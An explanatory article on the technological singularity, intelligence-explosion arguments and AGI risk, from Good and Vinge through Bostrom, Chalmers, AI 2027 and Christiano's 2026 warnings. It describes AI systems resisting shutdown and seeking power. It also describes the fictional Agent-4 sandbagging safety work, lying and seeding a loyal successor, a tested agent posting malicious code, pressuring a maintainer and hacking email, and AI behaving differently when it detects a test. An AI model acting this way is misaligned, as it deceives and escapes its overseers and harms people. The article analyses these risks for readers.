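# The technological singularity scenario and its link to the risks of AGI

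## What the technological singularity is and how the idea began

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence changes the world so fast that earlier expectations about the human future no longer apply. In the version most debated today, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones, and within a few years or less the world barely resembles what came before. Some people who expect this hope it will end disease and poverty, while others expect it to kill everyone. Many researchers doubt that it will happen at all.

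The scenario describes a move from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual tasks, a definition close to the one in Brundage's (2015) review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The process could continue at a steady pace, or fade because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. It could also become an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress until years of advances arrive in months or less. The singularity is the wider upheaval that would result from this explosion in AI development.

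Researchers who model the process argue mostly about two quantities. Returns to research effort, written r, compares the extra progress from better AI researchers with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Fully automated AI research speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1. Generation time is the time from one AI system to the better system it helps build. A common marker for when this process could run without people is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone like this will arrive. Useful timelines give a probability distribution and specify the milestone, since AGI, SAR and superintelligence could arrive years apart.

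### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that people were misunderstanding one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted the meanings into three groups in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that works on those dangers. For each group, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

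| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, AI included, with fair precision |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what such minds would do, so the future after them is wholly unpredictable |
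| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims are compatible and support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This is roughly the method of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known enthusiast for the singularity. The forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, under which no such description is possible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, under which progress should outpace the old curve once machines do the inventing.

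Hardly anyone in the debate acts as if they believe the strongest version of the event horizon idea, that nobody can foresee anything about the world after superintelligence. If it were true, there would also be no point in discussing risk, because nobody could forecast a catastrophe in that world or take steps to avoid one. They disagree about the intelligence explosion, and from here on "singularity" refers to the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.

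### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of the word for technology is second-hand. In a long memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer who died in 1957, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. It looked as if history were heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not carry on in its familiar form. That is all there is: one sentence, in Ulam's paraphrase, with no thinking machines in it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did more than anyone to spread the term, noticed the gap. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, and that for Vinge himself superhuman intelligence was the essence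 of the thing. (Ulam's memoir also has a sobering detail about von Neumann as a forecaster. He had been amazingly accurate about the events leading up to the Second World War, and then thought another calamity extremely likely almost as soon as it was over.)

In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that machines which had learned to think would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology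 over to machines and would no longer need to work. Good wrote that this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good's better-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument, in the passage that Vinge later quoted, has few steps:

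1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

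"Unquestionably" is too strong. The machine is by definition a better designer than any human, but the next improvement may still be out of reach for a designer that is only somewhat better. If difficulty rises faster than skill, improvement slows down. The modern arguments about r start from this gap in the argument. The proviso about docility is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which only helps if it is already willing to tell them.

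Later writers have split Good's term "docile" into several ideas. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. A misaligned system could still be under human control if people notice the fault and can switch it off. The most feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

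Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece held that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass a point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026). The mathematician Klainerman's sceptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's extinction warnings, including the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023, to Vinge's piece. Such warnings are older, however. In 1951 Turing wrote of machines taking control, and in 1959 Good wrote of extermination.

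Vinge developed the idea much more fully in the 1993 essay, which he gave as a talk at a NASA symposium. In the abstract, he writes that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build it as AI, large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

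Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would gain a similar lead over humans. The same gap in speed made Vinge doubt that anyone could safely confine such a mind. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited access to the outside, by captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice that also led to their release.

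Vinge listed physical extinction as one possible result and thought it might not be the scariest. He also described an optimistic version, with unlimited lifespans and humans becoming their own successors. He allowed that the singularity might never happen. In that case, he guessed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, though the world would still have some very powerful machines.

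### The curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, for instance by becoming infinite. A famous example comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. The formula gives an infinite number of people on the date in the title, which has just passed.

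Their reasoning was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at overcoming the hazards of nature, and its growth rate should rise with its size. This differs from ordinary exponential growth, where the rate stays fixed and every doubling takes equally long. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a talk for a mathematics conference, gives the equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the population, a is a constant and the best-fitting k is about 1. With k equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings of 32, 16, 8 and 4 years, and so on for ever, add up to only 64 years, so the population passes through infinitely many doublings in a finite time. The fitted curve was approximately

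N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out what this required: the doubling time, about 30 years in 1960, had to shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by the close of 2025.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026—they got it all wrong*, that the exact date was a joke, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention.

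The curve predicted population well for a surprisingly long time. Umpleby's list of the debate includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that the real population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. After that, it fell permanently behind it. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, when the actual population was about 7.5 billion.

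The more useful lesson is that the total stayed on schedule long after the feedback behind it had failed, so checking the total alone would not have revealed the failure. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year. By 1987 the curve required about 2.5 per cent, and actual growth was below 2. People who were living longer and better were choosing to have fewer children, but earlier growth kept the total ahead of the curve for years.

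The same algebra now appears in models of AI. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, written a month before von Foerster's date, point out that this kind of growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, with AI systems in place of people: more capable AI does more research, which makes AI more capable. The researchers whose equations they start from treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. A singularity in the sense used here requires only a long enough run of fast growth before some limit stops it. The fact that 13 November 2026 passed uneventfully is not direct evidence about whether AI can sustain such a run, since copying software does not depend on people wanting children. But it is a reason to examine every step in the AI feedback loop closely and to give less weight to how well a curve fits past data.

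### What would change, and in what order

An intelligence explosion would begin in software and reach the physical world later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI capabilities rise as AI improves AI in a feedback loop. A technology explosion follows as AI systems take on research in every other field. An industrial explosion comes last, when AI and robots build the factories, machines and power plants that produce more AI and robots.

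The order follows from how long each kind of work takes. A company can try a better training method as soon as it has computers free, because the method is only code, whereas a new drug has to go through human trials and a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* applies this to AI development itself, which has three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably be able to automate them in that order, which also runs from the shortest delays to the longest. If better software alone is enough to make progress accelerate, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If not, software and chip technology together might be enough, or failing that, all three loops. A software explosion could in principle happen inside one company's existing data centres, where outsiders would see little of it, while one that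 needed new chip factories would be slower and much easier to notice.

The stages already overlap to some extent. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. By mid-August, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day. The company also reported that its AI research still depended on human steering. So AI was producing major results in mathematics before it could do AI research unaided.

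MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what living through the later stages would be like by imagining the changes of the last hundred years compressed into ten. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would become about eight months. The Moon landing would follow the first satellite by 14 months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours.

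MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration. Research might go ten times faster, but people would still need sleep, parliaments would still need time to debate, and children would still take eighteen years to grow up. A decade with a century's worth of inventions would also require a century's worth of decisions about them, many hard to reverse, from institutions working at roughly their present speed.

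### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, but the two common measures of its speed give different results.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These ranges reflect how much people could do in the time available. In a fast takeoff they could do almost nothing they had not prepared beforehand, while a slow one would give them time to do a great deal, including building new institutions.

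In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore bring the fastest economic growth in history, and it might well count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale.

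Christiano's test distinguishes takeoffs by whether the world gets a visible warning. In his slow case, AI that falls short of superintelligence has already transformed the economy by the time superintelligence appears. In the fast case, a software explosion might finish while economic growth still looks ordinary. Slow takeoff is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, which Christiano has called very likely. "Slow" also does not mean "late", since a slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one in 2080.

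### What a forecast of doom or success combines

A prediction that AI will destroy humanity, or make everyone rich and healthy, combines three separate judgements: when AGI will arrive, whether an intelligence explosion will follow, and what the outcome will be. A person can answer any one of these without settling the others. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and was sure an explosion would follow, but thought the outcome would depend on the aims people gave the machines. Klainerman doubts that AGI is close and expects the big new ideas in AI to keep coming from humans, so the question of the outcome hardly arises for him. Someone else might expect AGI within two years and no explosion, but still fear what ordinary AGI could do in the wrong hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against treating the outcome as all or nothing, because a world that solved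 alignment could still end up under an AI-enabled dictatorship or with new weapons of mass destruction.

These judgements are rarely independent, because the same premise often supports several of them. Vinge, for example, argued that competition would make the singularity both hard to prevent and hard to survive. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage, he said, that a government that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first, so the singularity will come if it is possible. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, and that rivals would prefer the more dangerous models. A reader who accepts his view of competition will tend to expect the singularity sooner and expect it to go worse, but that doesn't show whether an early date itself adds to the danger.

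## The view that an intelligence explosion is likely and dangerous

People who think the singularity is likely and dangerous argue that AI, once it reaches roughly human level, will quickly go on to superintelligence. They also argue that a superintelligence will probably pursue something other than what people want, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Good sketched the first argument in a few lines, and the philosopher David Chalmers later worked it out much more carefully.

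### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that a sceptic could see exactly which step to deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI like that, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

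Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

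Chalmers has two main reasons to expect human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something comparable and do it faster. The brain also appears to be a physical machine, so a detailed enough simulation of one should behave as intelligently as the original. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which keeps disputes about consciousness out of the argument, since a system that outdoes every scientist would change the world whether or not it feels anything.

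Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. Machine learning probably is extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so this part of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010. It could still fail if human intelligence is at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that evolution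 stopped at that limit.

Only the last step of Chalmers's argument uses Good's feedback loop. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each AI designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale is in use. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started.

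Chalmers offers only weak evidence that the gains would not diminish. He points out that small differences in design ability between people lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, designed the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing was building on other people's mathematics, and we can learn little from one success picked with hindsight about whether each new design is harder to find than the last. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He argues that even if intelligence rose only a little, systems that ran much faster than human brains would produce some of the same effects. Later researchers have tried to replace the proportionality thesis with estimates of r.

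Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not assume a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. The danger depends on whether those other abilities include persuasion, strategy and war, since an AI could in principle become a superb programmer and stay a poor strategist.

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be people or AI systems choosing not to build the next system. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

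### Why a superintelligence might want the wrong things

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a mind far more intelligent than ours could be kind but would not necessarily be. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence could devote itself to curing disease or to making as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence would serve either goal equally well.

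The thesis is only about what is possible. If it is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine is not bound to be good, but it does not follow that its goals are likely to be harmful. Showing that requires a further claim about the goals that developers will actually produce.

Bostrom's next idea, instrumental convergence, explains how a goal can be harmful without being hostile. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and almost all are harder to reach once the agent is switched off. So agents with very different final goals all have reasons to acquire resources, improve themselves and survive. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, in which a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". They also retell an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about a computer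 whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. The computer sees that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help. It then looks for ways to weaken its opponents, and may conclude that the safest way to keep winning is to kill everyone.

An AI that wants power threatens humanity only if it can get enough of it. Bostrom calls this level of power a decisive strategic advantage, which the online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a superiority that would allow complete world domination. Whoever has this advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

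Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the constraints that keep people from using such an advantage would not apply to an AI. People will rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt far more than doubling would help. An AI that valued its billionth paperclip as much as its first would take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling its paperclips and a 49 per cent chance of losing them all, because on average it would end up with 1.02 times as many.

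### Why the first attempt would have to succeed

Engineers usually cope with unreliable technology by letting it fail and fixing it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this won't work for superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Developers don't write a modern system's goals into its code. They train the system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and the goals it ends up with can differ from what the training selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Their argument adds a claim about how likely unintended goals are, which the orthogonality thesis lacks. If most of the goals that score well in training are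 not quite the intended ones, developers should expect the system to end up with a goal they didn't intend.

If developers discover that an AI has the wrong aims while it is too weak to overpower humanity, they can retrain it, but the same mistake is fatal once the AI is strong enough. They have to do all their testing before that point, and their method for setting the AI's aims has to work after it. The tests cannot reproduce that later situation, because no tested system had the option of winning. An AI with unwanted aims would also have a reason to behave well until it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot bring the probe back to fix it, and small errors have destroyed several probes.

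Critics answer that Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between AI too weak to seize power and AI strong enough to do it. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems may try and fail, and people will learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that repairs that work on weak systems may not work on strong ones, and that the line exists however slowly developers approach it. At any pace, some system would be the first able to seize power, and nobody would have tested it in that position. But slow progress would allow tests on systems much closer to the dangerous kind. First attempts also sometimes succeed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first try after years of rehearsing the parts of the mission, though its engineers understood their rocket far better than anyone understands a trained AI. The argument gives good reason to expect a serious risk, but it does not justify the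 near-certainty in the book's title.

### Which premises need an explosion

Much of the case would survive if people went on directing AI research and progress stayed steady.

| Premise | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
| --- | --- |
| AI reaches human level and passes it | No. People could make all the improvements themselves |
| Superintelligence follows within a few years | Almost certainly. Without AI speeding up the research, it would probably take much longer |
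| Any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal | No |
| Most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown | No. This applies to any AI that plans well enough |
| Training often produces goals that developers did not intend | No |
| One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Not strictly, but an explosion makes it far more likely |
| The first attempt to control an AI able to overpower humanity must succeed | No, but an explosion leaves less time to prepare for it |

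Whether one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts weeks, a company with a six-month lead finishes before its rivals begin, whereas over ten years several companies go through it side by side and can check one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slower takeoff might not prevent domination, because a lead counts for more when progress is faster. If progress runs at five times its old pace, a one-year lead equals five years of progress at the old pace.

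An AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without any such advantage. It might destroy both civilisation and itself in an attack, or several AI systems might take power together.

### A worked example: AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts at the time, though their median dates were somewhat later.

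The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, a system called Agent-1 helps its programmers find better algorithms about 50 per cent faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. Chinese spies steal a copy of it a month later, which keeps China close behind. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any human.

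The superhuman programmers raise the pace only to about four times normal, because progress is now limited by the time experiments take to run and by judgement about which ones to try. In September, Agent-4 has that judgement and is better at AI research than any person. With 300,000 copies working at many times human speed, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in about a week. This is the intelligence explosion in the story, and OpenBrain has now passed the SAR milestone.

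Agent-4 is misaligned, for the kind of reason Yudkowsky and Soares give. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it pursues success and treats its developers' rules as obstacles to work around. OpenBrain has asked it to help design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to its network, which suggests, but does not prove, that it had been holding back. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the two endings diverge when a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with China close behind.

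In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims. Agent-5 is superintelligent, charming and extremely useful, and officials hand over more and more decisions to it while remaining formally in charge. The American and Chinese AI systems then agree on a joint successor, which they present to both governments as a peace treaty. In 2030, once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

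In the "slowdown" ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them lying and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker design that reasons in readable English and builds safer systems from there. It still reaches superintelligence in 2028. This time the AI follows human instructions, but they come from the few members of the committee, and most people have no share in controlling it.

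Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They do not recommend either. Each added detail makes a story like this more vivid but less probable, which weakens it as evidence. Comparing the endings is still informative, because both include an intelligence explosion and they differ in whether people act on an ambiguous warning and have a few months to spare. The catastrophe in the race ending also does not require a single dominant AI, since the American and Chinese systems work together.

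### Does "intelligence" change its meaning halfway?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, and they accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect that would be out of human control. They deny that an existential risk follows, because they think the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, which makes it invalid. The claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which covers the full range of human thinking and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

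They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is general, it should include the ability to reflect on goals. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that there are better things to live for, and an AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking could presumably do the same.

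If intelligence is merely instrumental, it is hard to see how the AI becomes dangerous. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, but they do nothing outside the game. Omohundro's chess computer is dangerous because it can reason about how things outside the game, such as electricity and its opponents, affect its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason this broadly would not also consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine a Go program that can work out that robbing a bank to bribe its opponent would help it win, but cannot work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They still accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

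The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about ethics but doubts that this would change what it does. An AI that wants paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would not switch. It might also recognize that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments but not care about obeying them.

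Häggström admits that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Chalmers frames the question as a disagreement between David Hume, who thought reason could serve any values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not sure. Even if Kant was right, people might not be safe. Häggström notes that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

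Häggström's reply deals with the charge that the argument is invalid. An AI would need a broad understanding of the world to be dangerous, but it could understand what people value without valuing it too. The reply is weaker as a prediction about real systems, because it assumes an agent with one fixed goal that treats everything else as a means. Chalmers warned in 2010 that AI systems might not work like that, and that humans may not either. Systems without a fixed goal might be easier to argue out of any aim, good or bad.

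### How its holders put the view in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who proposed an economic test for slow takeoff in 2018, gave one of the starkest recent warnings in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, when he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are running the world and anyone who wants to stop them, including the US president, is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano said the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

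A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that would slow them down much (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year if there was no slowdown. If almost all of the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence built this year would have a better than 30 per cent chance of taking over within the year.

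He expects AI to have the wrong aims because of the way companies train it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said training rewards an AI for getting a high score, not for helping people. When people rate an AI's answers, training makes highly rated answers more common. If the rater cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both earn the same score. The problem grows as AI becomes more capable, because raters can check less of its work and it gets better at making its answers look right. Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

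Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's human maintainer got in its way, the agent used fake accounts to pressure them. It also tried to hide what it had done and, as Field reports, hacked the maintainer's email. The agent was cheating at a task people had given it, which fits the explanation about scores better than it fits a long-term plan to seize power.

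Safety tests may also fail to reveal such behaviour. In another lecture, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and that they already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. He added that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and cause so much confusion that the public would not know whether to blame the AI, its makers or the government.

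People who accept roughly the same argument give very different odds of catastrophe. In 2021 Häggström put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 10 per cent over a hundred years. Christiano gives a similar figure for takeover in a single year. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Some of this gap comes from differences in dates, and takeover is not the same as extinction, though Christiano thinks many people would probably die. The argument shows how a catastrophe could happen, but estimates of its probability depend on judgements about training, timing and how well people respond.

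Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he estimates that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He worries that a company might see its AI going wrong during an intelligence explosion and be unable to slow down, because a rival had stolen its methods and would race ahead. He admits that few people share his view.

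He told Patel that better grading should help align the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves during the explosion, as Good also hoped in his proviso about a docile machine.

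## The view that an intelligence explosion is likely and worth seeking

Some people expect much the same acceleration as Christiano and Yudkowsky do, and want it to come soon. They think people can manage the dangers. They also think waiting does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure.

### Kurzweil's curves

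Ray Kurzweil's argument starts from the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, from the punched-card machines of around 1900 to the microchips of the time. The number kept rising through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil concluded that the trend does not depend on any particular device, because engineers find a new one when the old one reaches its limits. He argues that progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he calls this general pattern the law of accelerating returns.

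From these curves, Kurzweil concluded that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. The first date once looked very early but no longer stands out. For the second, he estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, which gives ten billion people a total of about 10^26. On his curve, a thousand dollars would buy that total capacity by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars on computers in a year, it would add 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

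Kurzweil doubted that this growth would ever reach a literal infinity. He thought growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that history would seem to break. He favoured doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. By his estimate, computing power per dollar took three years to double in the early twentieth century, two years in the middle of it and one year by the end. Leaving out constants, and writing W for the level of technology, two kinds of accelerating growth look like this:

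- dW/dt = W² reaches infinity on a definite date, like von Foerster's population curve.
- dW/dt = W ln W is doubly exponential. It keeps getting faster, but W is finite on every date.

The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is the step from computing power to intelligence. Doing a billion times as much arithmetic would not obviously make a machine a billion times as intelligent, and his curve doesn't show when anyone will write the software. The curve does support the more modest claim that steady hardware trends can last for a century while the underlying technology keeps changing.

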